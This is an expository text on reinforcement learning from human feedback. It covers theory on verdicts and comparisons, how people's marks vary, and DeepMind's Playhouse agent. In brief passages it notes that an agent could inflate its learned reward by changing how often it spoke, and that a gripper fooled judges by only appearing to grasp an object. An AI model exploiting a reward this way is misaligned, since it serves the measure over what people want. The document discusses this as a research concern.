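The constant κ is the reciprocal of the logistic curve's slope at the flattest point a score can reach. At a score z, this reciprocal is e^z + e^(−z) + 2, which is 4 at z = 0, about 150 at z = 5 and about 22,000 at z = 10. Chatterji and colleagues give exp(B) as the upper bound on κ, which omits the small constants but grows at the right rate.

Where the curve from score to pass rate is flat, improvements are hard to detect because they barely change the pass rate. Raising the score from 0 to 1 lifts the pass rate from 50% to 73%, and about 33 verdicts on each policy would separate the two policies by two standard errors. Raising it from 5 to 6 lifts the pass rate only from 99.3% to 99.75%, and the same separation would take about 2,000 verdicts on each.

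If only passes matter, ignoring such a small difference also does little harm. The problem is worse when the verdicts are only a means of finding an underlying reward. Du, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) study this case in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Feedback*. The agent should maximise total reward, and a person gives a thumbs up or down to each of m equal segments of an H-step episode. Their regret bound contains the factor exp(H·r_max/2m), where r_max is the largest reward for one step, and they prove that almost all of this exponential growth is unavoidable for any algorithm.

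If H·r_max is 10, the factor is 148 for one verdict per episode, 12 for two and 2.7 for five. A separate factor of √m grows with the number of verdicts, m, but the product still falls from 148 to 17 to 6. Du and colleagues find that splitting the episode hardly helps when people instead report a noisy total score for each segment. Splitting helps with yes-or-no answers because it keeps each answer on the steep part of the curve.

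Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Segment Reward Feedback under Linear Function Approximation*, extend these results to worlds with an unlimited number of states, provided that known features describe the states. They also let the algorithm choose where to cut each episode. Equal segments gave the best guarantee, but only in the bound that their proof method yields, so well-chosen cuts might still help in practice. People must also be able to judge each segment on its own, which is hard if it only shows an agent walking down a corridor.

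### What a verdict is worth

Information theory gives another view of the same flattening. If an agent passes with probability p, the average information in a verdict is at most:

$$h(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

| Pass rate | Bits per verdict | Failures in 1,000 verdicts | Verdicts for 100 bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.00 | 500 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.72 | 200 | 139 |
| 90% | 0.47 | 100 | 213 |
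| 95% | 0.29 | 50 | 349 |
| 99% | 0.08 | 10 | 1,238 |

When an agent passes 95% of the time, a failure carries 4.3 bits of information and a pass only 0.07, yet labellers spend nearly all their time on passes.

Labellers' mistakes make this worse. Suppose they reverse 5% of verdicts at random. An agent that never failed would still pass only 95% of its episodes, and the 0.29 bits per verdict would all be noise. For an agent that truly succeeds 95% of the time, each verdict carries about 0.17 bits of information about its real success, compared with 0.71 for one that succeeds half the time.

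Later rounds of labelling therefore need more verdicts, or better-chosen ones, for the same amount of learning. Harder instructions would bring the pass rate back towards a half. Comparisons can also help, because a labeller's choice between two successful attempts may still be hard to predict, though it teaches little if the labeller is guessing. A project could also send people the episodes that the reward model scores as doubtful. This spares them from judging obvious passes but misses failures that the model confidently scores as successes, so people should also label some randomly chosen episodes.

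### Why the past can matter

An agent whose score is already high should avoid risks, so the best policy may depend on the episode so far. Suppose that near the end the agent can play safe, which leaves its score unchanged, or gamble, which raises or lowers the score by 2 with even odds. With a score of −2, the agent passes 12% of the time if it plays safe and 26% if it gambles. With a score of 2, it passes 88% of the time if it plays safe and 74% if it gambles. The agent should therefore gamble in the first case and play safe in the second, even if it is in the same place with the same options.

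The square-root theorem does not guarantee an efficient search, and searching through every policy that depends on the whole past could take impossibly long. To make the search efficient, Chatterji and colleagues assume that the features add up over steps, that different steps use separate features, and that the world is explorable. A world is explorable if, for every direction in feature space, some policy moves the episode's expected features at least a fixed distance that way. The planner can then replace the full history with three running totals, one for the score and two for the bonuses, and find a nearly optimal policy in reasonable time.

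This efficiency slows learning somewhat. At episode t, the agent follows an exploration policy with probability t^(−1/3), which is 10% at episode 1,000 and 1% at episode one million. Regret over N episodes grows with N^(2/3), so halving the average loss takes eight times as many episodes. Du and colleagues avoid the difficult search by maximising total reward, for which a policy without memory is enough, but that policy may not earn the most passes. *Reinforcement Learning from Multi-level and Episodic Human Feedback* (2025) replaces pass and fail with several grades, but its best policy may still depend on history.

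A judge's standards can also depend on the past. In one of Early and colleagues' simulated tasks, reaching a treasure earns a reward only if the agent has first collected a key, but the recorded state contains only the agent's position. A reward model that scores each state separately cannot represent this rule, but their network with memory can. The agent received the network's memory along with the reward, because its position alone did not show whether it had the key. Early and colleagues add that people's judgements may also depend on history for less rational reasons, such as giving too much weight to the peak and the end of an experience.

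### When judges expect the wrong thing

A judge who watches a whole episode sees how it turned out, but a judge comparing short clips has to imagine the rest. If one clip ends with the agent carrying the duck towards a door on the left, and another with the agent heading right, the judge will probably prefer the clip where the agent is heading for the door they think leads to the bedroom. If they are wrong about the door, a reward model that simply adds up the rewards in each clip may learn to reward walking to the wrong one.

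Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose that a judge scores a clip by its rewards so far plus V, the judge's estimate of what will follow from its last state. The probability of choosing clip A is then:

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\left(\sum_{A} r + V(s_A) - \sum_{B} r - V(s_B)\right)$$

Fitting r and V together separates what the judge wants from what the judge expects. In the duck example, V would be high at the wrong door, but r would not. The agent can then discard V and pursue r using its own, better knowledge of the house.

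Their theorem gives conditions under which this works. The judge's preferences over complete futures must follow some reward function, and the judge must prefer a clip exactly when they prefer the future they imagine after it. The imagined future may be inaccurate, but its long-run course must not depend on where the clip ended. Under these conditions, any pair of r and V that reproduces all the judge's choices contains a reward that ranks complete futures as the judge does.

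Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated judges who both wanted the agent to reach the top right corner. One knew that the walls were solid, and the other believed the agent could walk through a wall and reappear on the opposite side. The method recovered the same reward from both, but it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. That is about 300 choices for each of the 50 numbers it had to learn, even though the judges obeyed the formula exactly. Comparing only clips that end in the same state is quicker, because V cancels.

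The method is unreliable if judges have false beliefs about the world and score each action by how far it falls short of the best one available, as another theory holds that people do. In that case, none of the three methods that Marklund and Van Roy compare reliably recovers the right reward. The method also assumes that the judge can see everything that matters to the reward, which was not true when the gripper only appeared to grasp an object. Playhouse raters were less prone to this problem than judges of isolated clips, because they could look ahead to see what a step led to before marking it.

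### What copying costs in theory

Suppose a cloned policy makes a mistake with probability ε at each step, the agent can earn one point per step, and one mistake can cost all the points that remain. The expected loss is then at most:

$$\varepsilon\,(H + (H-1) + \dots + 1) = \varepsilon\,\frac{H(H+1)}{2}$$

With one mistake per thousand steps, the loss is limited to about 88 points in an episode of 420 steps and about 353 in one of 840. Doubling the episode's length quadruples the possible loss. Ross and Bagnell made this classic argument against cloning in 2010, and in some environments the loss does grow this way.

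Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that the growth often comes from the way earlier analyses counted errors. They consider cloning with the logarithmic loss, the usual choice. For an expert who always takes the same action in the same situation, the loss relative to the expert is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than:

$$8R\,\frac{\ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

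R is the largest possible total reward, |Π| is the number of policies the learner can choose from, and n is the number of demonstrations. The length of the episode does not appear. The proof is based on how often the copy and the expert disagree at least once in an episode. They face the same situations until their first disagreement, so it doesn't matter which of them acts up to that point. An episode with a disagreement can lose at most R, however many mistakes follow.

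The loss is completely independent of episode length only if the set of policies contains the expert's, the learner uses the same network at every step, and the total reward has a fixed ceiling, such as one point for a duck on the shelf. If the agent can earn a point at every step, R equals H and the loss grows in proportion to the length. If the learner uses a separate policy for each step, the loss grows quadratically again. In Foster and colleagues' tests on a simulated walker and an Atari game, the loss stayed level or fell slightly as episodes became longer. However, their experts were trained agents, which are easier for a network to copy than a crowd of people.

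Human players vary, and when the expert's actions are partly random, Foster and colleagues' guarantee improves only with the square root of n. In that case, if a point is available at every step, the number of demonstrations needed can again grow with the square of the length. *Learn from What We HAVE* (2025) draws on a related result by Setlur and colleagues. When experts solve the same task in different ways, the shortfall from imitation shrinks in proportion to √(1/n), while with a learned verifier that picks among proposed actions it can shrink in proportion to 1/n. Reducing the shortfall tenfold would take a hundred times as much data with imitation and ten times as much with the verifier.

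The cloning bounds measure the agent's loss relative to its demonstrator, who may be mediocre, whereas Chatterji and colleagues' theorem on verdicts measures loss relative to the best possible policy.

### Is judging easier to learn than doing?

A reward model cannot contain more information about people's preferences than the data it was trained on, so training one first seems unnecessary if a policy can learn directly from the same judgements. In *All Roads Lead to Likelihood*, Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) prove that the two methods produce the same policy if the reward model and the policy can express the same set of preferences and training finds the exact optimum.

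In practice, Swamy and colleagues got better results by learning a reward model first than by training directly on the preferences. They trained language models to summarise posts by both routes, using the same starting model, preference data and optimiser. Another language model, GPT-4o, preferred the summaries from the reward-model route more often. The advantage stayed at about 10 to 12 percentage points as they varied the amount of preference data.

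Their preferred explanation is that judging is simpler to learn than doing. A network only has to check that a path reaches the exit without crossing a wall to recognise a good route through a maze, but it has to choose the right direction at every junction to walk one. Training a simple judge first narrows the search to policies that are best by some simple standard.

If this explanation is right, the advantage should disappear when judging a task is as hard as doing it. Swamy and colleagues tested this in two ways. With summaries of only two words, the advantage fell to about one percentage point. It disappeared when summaries were scored by word overlap with a reference summary, because a judge would need to know the reference, and anyone who knew it could copy it. These are good tests, but neither measures simplicity directly, and very short summaries also leave less room for one method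 to beat another.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025) found evidence against part of this account in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* A policy fitted directly to preferences can also judge answers by the probabilities it gives them, but it is usually less accurate than a separate reward model. They prove that a policy can judge perfectly without becoming much better at producing answers, so the gap need not come from the extra burden of learning to produce good ones.

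Razin and colleagues then trained models to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point in a network once and return to the start. The directly fitted policy judged 99.3% of test pairs correctly, against 98.0% for the separate reward model, yet it could not produce a single correct route. They attribute the policy's usually lower accuracy to its greater reliance on exact wording. This weakens the claim that a model judges less accurately because it must also learn to perform the task. A model that judges well may still perform very badly, in which case further training helps only if the agent sometimes produces behaviour worth rewarding.

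Summarising also differs from acting in a house. The result of adding a word to a text is fully predictable, so a language model gains no new information about its environment from practice. An agent in a house learns from practice what happens when it pushes a chair or misses a shelf. People's judgements of its behaviour also add data that the demonstrations did not contain. The equivalence theorem therefore gives no reason to expect cloning alone to match an agent that also receives judgements and practice.

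Demonstrations may still be more informative when labels are scarce. In *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026) calculated how far different kinds of feedback narrow down an unknown reward. With five queries each, demonstrations narrowed it most, because each one implies that the chosen actions were at least as good as all the alternatives. With unlimited data, comparisons narrowed it most, because they can rank any two paths, including two bad ones. Even unlimited feedback from one environment left some rewards indistinguishable. The analysis assumes a teacher who makes almost no mistakes and a learner that infers a reward from demonstrations instead of copying them.

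### Large networks and inconsistent judges

The verdict theorem's bound depends on the number of states. For the Playhouse agent, the number of possible camera images alone has almost 50,000 digits. Liu and colleagues replace the number of states with the number of features, but someone has to supply those features in advance, while a neural network learns its own. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (2025) allows much more general functions and extends its results to choices between episodes. Those functions are closer to a neural network, but a proof that some algorithm can learn a function does not guarantee that gradient descent will learn it, or that a network's errors will stay small on behaviour it has never seen.

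The theorems about verdicts also assume that all the labels reflect the same fixed weights. They allow for random error, but only the kind the logistic curve describes, where judges are unsure about borderline cases and reliable about clear ones. If half the judges fail any episode with a broken lamp and the other half ignore lamps, an otherwise perfect delivery that breaks a lamp will pass 50% of the time. In a model with a single score, that delivery gets a borderline score even though every judge is certain. If judges become stricter as the agent improves, as Knox and Stone suspected, the weights change, and old labels reflect a standard the judges no longer use.

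The combined preferences of several judges can form a cycle. Suppose one judge ranks three clips A, B, C, a second ranks them B, C, A, and a third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Swamy and colleagues show that no Bradley-Terry model can reproduce such preferences, because A would need a higher score than B, B than C, and C than A. With equal numbers of each comparison, the best fit gives all three clips the same score and predicts a 50-50 split for every pair, although the true split is 67 to 33. More labels from the same judges would reduce the uncertainty in the scores but would not correct this error.

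## What people mean by good and bad

The theorems above treat every judgement as a noisy measurement of one fixed reward. Studies of people who train simulated dogs and small robots suggest that the same judgement can mean different things to different trainers, and that its meaning can depend on what the agent did shortly before. A trainer may use "good" to give the agent a reward to collect, to say that the action was right, or to encourage the agent for doing better than last time. A learning algorithm has to assume one of these meanings.

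### Four readings of the same marks

Suppose a simulated dog has to get from a gate to a house. It can trample through a flowerbed, take a long path of four steps or take a short path of two. At first it usually tramples the flowerbed, so on the three occasions when it tries the long path, the trainer marks all four steps good. Soon the dog takes the long path every time, and the trainer marks its first step bad. The dog then tries the short path, and the trainer marks both steps good. If good counts as +1 and bad as −1, the four readings give these results:

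| Reading of a mark | Long path | Short path | What the dog learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward to collect | 3.5 in total | 2 in total | take the long path |
| Long-run value of the action (TAMER) | 0.5 for the first step | 1 for the first step | take the short path |
| Statement that the action was right (Advise) | 94% likely to be right | 80% likely to be right | take the long path |
| Advantage over current behaviour (COACH) | last mark lowers its probability | last marks raise its probability | shift towards the short path |

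Ordinary reinforcement learning adds up the marks along each path, so it favours the path with more praised steps. TAMER compares only the average marks for each path's first step.

Advise, which Griffith and colleagues proposed in 2013, treats each mark as a vote on whether the action was the right one. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019), in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks*, give its formula. If the trainer is correct with probability C, and an action has Δ more good marks than bad ones, the probability that the action is right is:

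$$P = \frac{C^{\Delta}}{C^{\Delta} + (1-C)^{\Delta}}$$

The table uses C = 0.8. The long path's first step has three good marks and one bad one, so Δ is 2. Old praise counts as much as new criticism, so the trainer would have to mark that step bad twice more before Advise favoured the short path.

COACH comes from MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017), in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*. It treats a mark as an estimate of the advantage:

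$$A^{\pi}(s,a) = Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^{\pi}(s)$$

The advantage of an action a is Q − V, where Q is the expected return if the agent takes a and then follows its current policy π, and V is the expected return if it follows π from the start. For a dog that is trampling flowers, the long path has a positive advantage, but the advantage becomes negative once the dog has mastered the short path. COACH uses each human judgement once, to raise or lower the probability of the action, and doesn't build a reward model.

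COACH only works as intended if trainers give marks this way. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can learn sub-optimal behaviour from marks that express rewards, right actions or even advantages. They proved that a modified version converges for all three.

TAMER has a different weakness, which MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated on a small wheeled robot. They taught it to stay still near a ball by rapidly pressing the reward button many times, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. When it saw both objects, it correctly stayed still. They rewarded this with a single press, and the robot then drove forward. The single press was weaker than the earlier bursts, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying below the predicted reward for driving. Under COACH, any praise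 for staying makes staying more likely.

### Treats for walking in circles

Ho, Cushman and colleagues, in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people give marks that an agent could safely treat as rewards. They describe an owner who gives a dog a biscuit for every step along a path towards the house and nothing for a step back. From three steps away, a dog that walks straight in gets three biscuits, while one that paces back and forth for 30 steps gets 15. A dog that discounts later biscuits goes inside only if its discount factor is below about 0.62, and the Playhouse agent's discount factor was 0.96.

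In the first experiment, 39 people saw 24 single steps, each by a different dog, and rated them on a slider that ran from an electric shock to several treats. The ratings from 36 of them would reward a dog for going round in circles, judging by their own answers about which mixtures of treats and punishments a dog would find worthwhile. A second group of 80 people gave much the same result, whether the slider offered physical treats and shocks or only praise and scolding. People in both groups apparently meant their ratings as feedback on which steps were right, not as rewards for the dog to accumulate.

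Knox and Stone (2014), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, call such rewarded loops "positive circuits" and trace them to a human tendency to give more positive reward than negative. They found that discounting later reward heavily helps. TAMER is the extreme case, since it ignores later marks entirely. Another remedy is to return the agent to the start when it reaches the goal and let the session continue. In the biscuit example, walking to the house repeatedly then earns one biscuit per step, compared with half a biscuit for pacing. Continuing the session this way let agents that plan ahead learn from human marks, but the problem returned when the agents mainly updated their estimates for states near their current position.

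Ratings don't always lean positive. In Ho and colleagues' first experiment, the average rating was −0.03 on a scale from −1 to 1. Their participants rated every possible step once, including all the wrong ones, and the instructions described the scale as balanced. In live training, a trainer sees more correct steps as the agent improves, which could explain some of the excess praise.

### Marks depend on what came before

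MacGlashan and colleagues tested whether people judge the same step differently after different histories. Online workers (number not reported) trained a virtual dog to reach a goal quickly without crossing certain squares. The dog's behaviour was scripted. In the first two episodes, depending on the group, it crossed the forbidden squares, took a permitted detour or took the best route. In the third, every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared how the groups rated its first step on a scale from −50 to 50.

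The average rating was 9.8 if the dog had previously crossed the forbidden squares, −18.3 if it had already been taking the detour, and −10.8 if it had been taking the best route. The raters' tiredness cannot explain the difference, because all the groups were rating the third episode.

These results show that marks depend on the agent's earlier behaviour, but they don't fit COACH's reading exactly. A dog that keeps taking the same detour is behaving no better or worse than before, so its advantage is about zero. But people gave it clearly negative marks, which did not differ significantly from those for a dog whose behaviour had got worse.

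Marks for correct steps don't follow the advantage exactly either. Ho and colleagues had 41 people train a dog that was scripted to improve for four days and then perform perfectly for seven. On a scale from −1 to 1, praise for the intermediate steps fell by about 0.05 a day but was still about 0.43 on day 12, even though the advantage of a correct step is zero once the dog always takes it. People seem to combine a fixed idea of right and wrong with a comparison to the agent's usual behaviour.

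The same 41 people judged the dog's ability well, with an average correlation of 0.93 between their ratings and its true skill. Their ratings of its daily improvement correlated only 0.49 with the real changes. This is a problem for any method that needs people to mark improvement from one session to the next, though recognising progress within a single episode may be easier.

Ho and colleagues required a rating after every step. *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, 2020) reports that trainers who can choose when to respond give fewer marks as training goes on, and that some stop once the agent has learned the task. A missing mark may therefore mean that the step was correct and no longer worth mentioning, or that the trainer was tired. An algorithm that treats a missing mark as zero reward could unlearn behaviour the trainer was happy with, whereas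 COACH leaves the policy unchanged.

### Marks that arrive late

A person watching live reacts about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds after the event. By then, an agent that takes 15 actions a second, as the early Playhouse agent did, has taken another 3 to 12 actions. TAMER spreads each mark over the actions in that window. MacGlashan and colleagues' robot, which chose an action every 33 milliseconds, assigned each ordinary mark to the action six steps earlier and to those before it, with 5% less weight for each step further back. But in a study described by Arzate Cruz and Igarashi, some people gave marks in advance, to steer what the agent would do next.

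Arakawa, Kobayashi and colleagues (2018), in *DQN-TAMER*, measured the effect of delay with simulated observers. Their agent had to find a goal five squares away in a maze. The maze gave a reward of 1 at the goal and a small penalty for each step. The observer marked each move good if it reduced the distance to the goal and bad otherwise. In the delayed condition, 30% of the marks arrived at once, 60% one step late and 10% two steps late, so an algorithm that attached each mark to the latest action would attach 70% of them to the wrong action.

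Adding the marks to the maze's reward helped DQN, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, when the marks came without delay. When they were delayed, DQN did about as well without them. DQN-TAMER instead trains two networks, one to predict the long-term reward from the maze and one to predict the observer's marks. It spreads each mark evenly over the last three actions and chooses the action with the highest weighted sum of the two predictions. The weight on the marks shrinks over time, so the choice depends increasingly on the predicted maze reward.

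DQN-TAMER learned faster than the alternatives even though its assumption about the delay was wrong. When the observer stopped giving marks after 30 episodes, an agent that relied only on marks stopped improving, while DQN-TAMER kept learning from the maze's programmed reward. This robustness is lost when human judgements define the task, because there is no programmed reward to fall back on.

In one demonstration, a toy car learned to navigate a maze from a real person's facial expressions, although the software misread about 15% of them. Recording episodes and letting raters choose the moment to mark, as in the Playhouse, largely avoids the problem of reaction time.

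### How far labellers agree

People given the same instructions can use marks differently. Ho and colleagues grouped their 39 participants by how they rated the 22 steps that did not start at the house. Fifteen rewarded correct steps and punished incorrect ones. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even one that led away from the house. The remaining eight fell into smaller groups. Participants also disagreed about the strength of the marks. When asked whether a dog would accept one shock followed by one biscuit, 16 thought it would prefer neither, 16 thought it would prefer the pair, and seven thought it wouldn't care.

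Extra labellers help most when each question has a right answer and the labellers make mistakes independently. If each labeller is right 80% of the time, a majority of three is right 90% of the time and a majority of five 94%. If each is right only 60% of the time, a majority of five is right just 68% of the time. Even fairly reliable labellers can disagree often, since two who are each right 80% of the time agree on only 68% of yes-or-no questions.

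A simple majority also gives careless and careful labellers equal weight. *MTIRL* (Guo, Norman and Gerding, 2022) estimates each labeller's reliability and weights their votes accordingly. Suppose a labeller who is right 90% of the time marks an action good, and two who are right 60% of the time mark it bad. The majority would label the action bad, but if good and bad were equally likely beforehand, there is an 80% chance that it is good. In tests with simulated labellers, the method was more accurate than majority voting. It also has labellers judge an action again when their combined verdict is uncertain.

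MTIRL has no correct answers to check labellers against, so it raises a labeller's estimated reliability when they agree with the pooled verdict and lowers it when they don't. That makes sense if dissenters are making mistakes, but if a minority of judges care about broken lamps and the majority do not, the method will rate the minority as less reliable. Most of the disagreement in Ho and colleagues' experiment appears to have been about what the marks were for, and a larger panel would not have resolved it.

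### Are comparisons more consistent?

There are good reasons to expect comparisons to be more consistent than marks, though they don't establish that comparisons are. Two clips side by side give the labeller a fixed reference point, so the choice should depend less on the agent's past behaviour, which clearly affected the marks in MacGlashan and colleagues' study. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues add that it is hard to tell whether a single movement of a many-jointed simulated robot is good or bad, while people can judge the outcome of a longer clip directly. A proper test of consistency would have the same people mark and compare the same clips, then do both again later.

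Results from trained robots are only indirect evidence, because they also depend on the learning algorithm. In *Freeform Preference Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (Torne, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026), a simulated robot had to place two objects in the right containers in the right order. Policies trained on overall preferences succeeded 73% to 79% of the time, compared with 17% for a method that used success labels and time to completion. The data contained few complete successes, so most success labels were "no". In a second simulated task, placing a nut on a peg quickly, the two approaches performed about equally well.

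The main objection to comparisons is that two open-ended episodes may have too little in common. In one of Torne and colleagues' tasks, a robot had to move toast onto a plate with a spatula. One attempt might use the gripper's fingers, which is unhygienic, while another uses the spatula but drops the toast. Which attempt is better depends on how much the labeller cares about hygiene. Short clips can also be hard to compare because they may come from different stages of the task.

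Researchers can make comparisons easier by repeating the same situation. Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026), in *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, showed labellers pairs of routes with the same start, goal and obstacles. A simulator can repeat the duck task in the same way, but repetition is harder when the agent is talking with a person, whose replies change with what the agent does. Even with identical scenes, labellers would still have to choose between clean fingers and dropped toast.

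### Asking for more than one bit

A finer scale adds less information than it seems to. Ho and colleagues' slider allowed any value between −1 and 1, but 79% of the ratings fell within 0.05 of one of its five labelled points. In practice it was close to a five-point scale, which can carry at most 2.3 bits per answer.

Labellers can also show what they based their judgement on. In *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Guan, Verma and colleagues, 2021), people marked an action good or bad and highlighted the relevant objects on the screen. The software then blurred everything else and trained the agent to value its actions the same way in the blurred and original images. This method needed more than 30% fewer human responses than marks alone. Each response took more work, although software that detects and tracks objects did part of the highlighting.

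The person can also name a better action. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi report a comparison in which this advice took less training time than good-or-bad marks, produced better performance and frustrated users less. But the adviser must know what the agent should have done, so the method loses some of the advantage that judging has over demonstrating.

Torne and colleagues let labellers choose their own criteria, such as speed, hygiene or careful placement, and pick the better attempt on each. For the toast task, labellers made 1,477 choices about 295 pairs of attempts, using 41 different descriptions of the criteria. Each choice took about half as long as giving a single overall preference, because labellers watched each pair once and answered about five questions about it. The reward model takes a criterion as text and gives a separate score for it, and the policy receives the scores for all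 the criteria.

Across four tasks on a real robot arm, this method beat the next-best one by 38 percentage points on average, with 20 attempts per method. The gain was less clear in simulation. With the same number of comparisons, success at placing two objects rose only from 79% to 84%, which is within the margin of error. The score on the peg task, which rewards fast successes, rose from 0.73 to 1.19.

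The criteria also showed how labellers' standards changed as the robot learned to fold shorts. At first, labellers judged whether it made each fold at all. Once it folded reliably, they judged wrinkles and alignment. A single overall mark would have hidden this change, but with named criteria the earlier judgements about folding remain valid.

Nayak and colleagues asked labellers to add reasons to their choices, such as "safe clearance" or "shorter path". Using 350 comparisons, they trained reward models for a simulated off-road robot, with and without the reasons. They also tried regularisation, a penalty on large rewards and on abrupt changes from one step to the next, which requires no extra work from labellers. Three people then compared the resulting routes without knowing which method had produced them. The table gives the results for the two weights that the researchers placed on the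 learned reward, 0.1 and 0.2:

| Reward model trained on | Reached goal safely (0.1 / 0.2) | Chosen by judges (0.1 / 0.2) |
|---|---|---|
| Choices only | 67% / 65% | 33% / 23% |
| Choices and reasons | 73% / 68% | 65% / 67% |
| Choices, with regularisation | 75% / 82% | 68% / 82% |
| Choices and reasons, with regularisation | 78% / 73% | 67% / 80% |

Adding reasons roughly doubled or tripled how often the judges chose the robot's routes, but regularisation alone did at least as well. With regularisation, adding reasons raised the success rate at the lower weight, reduced it at the higher one and made little difference to how often the judges chose the robot's routes. The reasons may therefore have helped mainly by making a small reward model less erratic, which regularisation can also do without asking labellers for anything more.

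## The Playhouse experiment

The studies above show how marks can go wrong with a simulated dog or a small robot, but not whether marks help an agent with the open-ended requests people make in a house. Abramson and colleagues tested this in the Playhouse in 2022. They collected more than five million marks and compared an agent that had only imitated people with one that had also learned from the marks. The second agent did better on every test, but it also had extra practice in the house and drew on more human work, so the improvement doesn't directly measure the effect of the marks.

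### Setters and solvers

Every episode pairs a setter, who types instructions and questions, with a solver, who carries them out or answers. An episode lasts five minutes, and the setter decides when to move on to the next request. Some setters could ask for anything. Others received a prompt, such as "Ask the other player to lift something", and made up a specific request to fit it. Sessions with agents used 15 prompts for instructions and 10 for questions. A prompt could also require the setter to do something further, such as refer to objects by colour or use words like "behind" and "between". *Creating Multimodal Interactive Agents with Imitation and Self-Supervised Learning* explains that DeepMind used prompts because people who play freely may settle into a few favourite activities, while a fixed script would cover only what the researchers had thought of.

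Abramson and colleagues recorded people playing with each other and people setting tasks for an agent trained by imitation. They also recorded sessions in which a second person, the co-pilot, watched from the agent's viewpoint, took over when it was clearly failing, finished the task and handed back control. The co-pilot recordings often show a mistake followed directly by its correction.

### Five million marks

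Raters watched the recordings from the solver's viewpoint, with the dialogue alongside. They were to mark progress and clear mistakes, and to mark anything irrelevant to the instruction as negative. In the duck example, negative events also included wandering into any room but the bedroom, leaving the duck anywhere but the shelf, and saying random words.

Raters marked every utterance in a conversation as positive or negative. If the setter asks whether there is a purple rocket in the room and there is, "yes" gets a positive mark and "no" a negative one. If the solver has to put a ball in a box and asks whether the setter means the white ball or the red one, it gets a positive mark because the question is relevant. If it then says "three beds", it gets a negative mark.

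Abramson and colleagues collected 5,104,000 marks on 364,690 episodes, or about 14 per episode. The marked recordings would take about three and a half years to watch at normal speed. Most episodes had one rater, and the average was 1.2, so the reward model had to average out differences between raters across similar events in different episodes. Abramson and colleagues do not report how often raters agreed on marks. The nearest figure is from *Imitating Interactive Intelligence*, where individual pass-or-fail verdicts on human solvers matched the majority verdict 88% of the time.

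The trained reward model gave sensible scores in the examples that Abramson and colleagues show. In one recording, a setter asked for a row of yellow fruit. The reward rose when the agent picked up a yellow fruit and again when it put the fruit on the floor, and it fell when the agent grabbed a red one. In another recording, the researchers replaced an agent's correct answers with wrong ones. The reward became negative, though less so for a plausible wrong answer than for an incoherent one. These are only a few examples, and the study reports no overall accuracy for the reward model.

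### Practice with a recorded setter

Both agents began as the same kind of policy, trained by behaviour cloning on recordings of two people. The baseline, BC, used only cloning. The other agent, BC+RL, was then trained in the house by reinforcement learning with the learned reward, while it continued to imitate people.

The agent needs someone to give it instructions while it practises, but reinforcement learning requires far more episodes than people could take part in. Abramson and colleagues therefore used setter replay. The software rebuilds the house as it was at the start of a recorded episode, then repeats the human setter's movements and words step by step while the agent acts freely. The agent's reward at each step is the change in the IBT utility.

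The training loss combines the two sources of learning:

$$L = L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{move}} + 5L^{\text{BC}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{\text{CSS}} + 0.5L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{move}} + 0.1L^{\text{RL}}_{\text{lang}} + L^{\text{V}} + 0.001L^{\text{KL}}$$

The BC terms train the agent to predict what human solvers did and typed. CSS is the task of telling whether an image and a piece of text belong together. The RL terms make actions more likely when they lead to more reward than expected, and V trains the part of the network that predicts this expected reward. Each update uses 96 sequences of human play and 96 of the agent's own practice, each 50 steps long.

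The KL term penalises the agent for drifting from the original cloned policy. Abramson and colleagues found that only the component that decides when to speak needed it. They don't describe what happened without the penalty. Since raters marked every utterance, the agent could increase its reward by changing how often it spoke.

During replay, the agent can't converse with the setter. If it asks which ball the setter means, the recording continues unchanged. The reward model may still reward the question, because raters approved of relevant questions, but the agent can't learn to use the answer because it never gets one. The agent can also practise only on requests that people have already made. The recorded setter can get in the agent's way, since its movements don't depend on where the agent is.

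To get around these limits, Abramson and colleagues trained another agent to imitate human setters and let it give the instructions. In live sessions and on a set of easier test scenarios, solvers that practised with this artificial setter did as well as those that practised with replay, but they did worse on difficult scenarios.

### Tasks that a program can check

During practice, the average learned reward rose steadily, and by about as much on held-out episodes as on training episodes. The agent had therefore not just memorised particular requests. But the same reward model scored both sets, so this result cannot show whether people would find the behaviour better.

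Six scripted tasks gave a more independent check, because BC+RL never received their scores as a reward. In each task, the agent receives an instruction built from a template, and a program checks whether the agent succeeded. The tasks are going to an object, lifting an object, placing one object next to another, naming a colour, counting, and reporting whether something exists.

On the "Position" task, the cloned agent's success rate levelled off after about 700,000 updates, so it probably didn't just need longer training on the same recordings. Adding reinforcement learning roughly doubled the success rate. The agent trained with both methods also beat the cloned agent on the other five tasks.

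Scripted tasks are a narrow test, though. A programmer has to decide how high an object must be raised to count as lifted, and a correct answer of "sky blue" can fail if the program accepts only "blue". Human judgements are a better guide to how an agent handles ordinary requests.

### The 162 scenarios

The second test used a method from *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja, Carnevale and colleagues, 2022). The software replays the beginning of a recorded episode, forcing the agent to repeat the original solver's actions. The agent takes over at a chosen point, such as just after an instruction. Human raters then watch what it does and mark the first success or failure.

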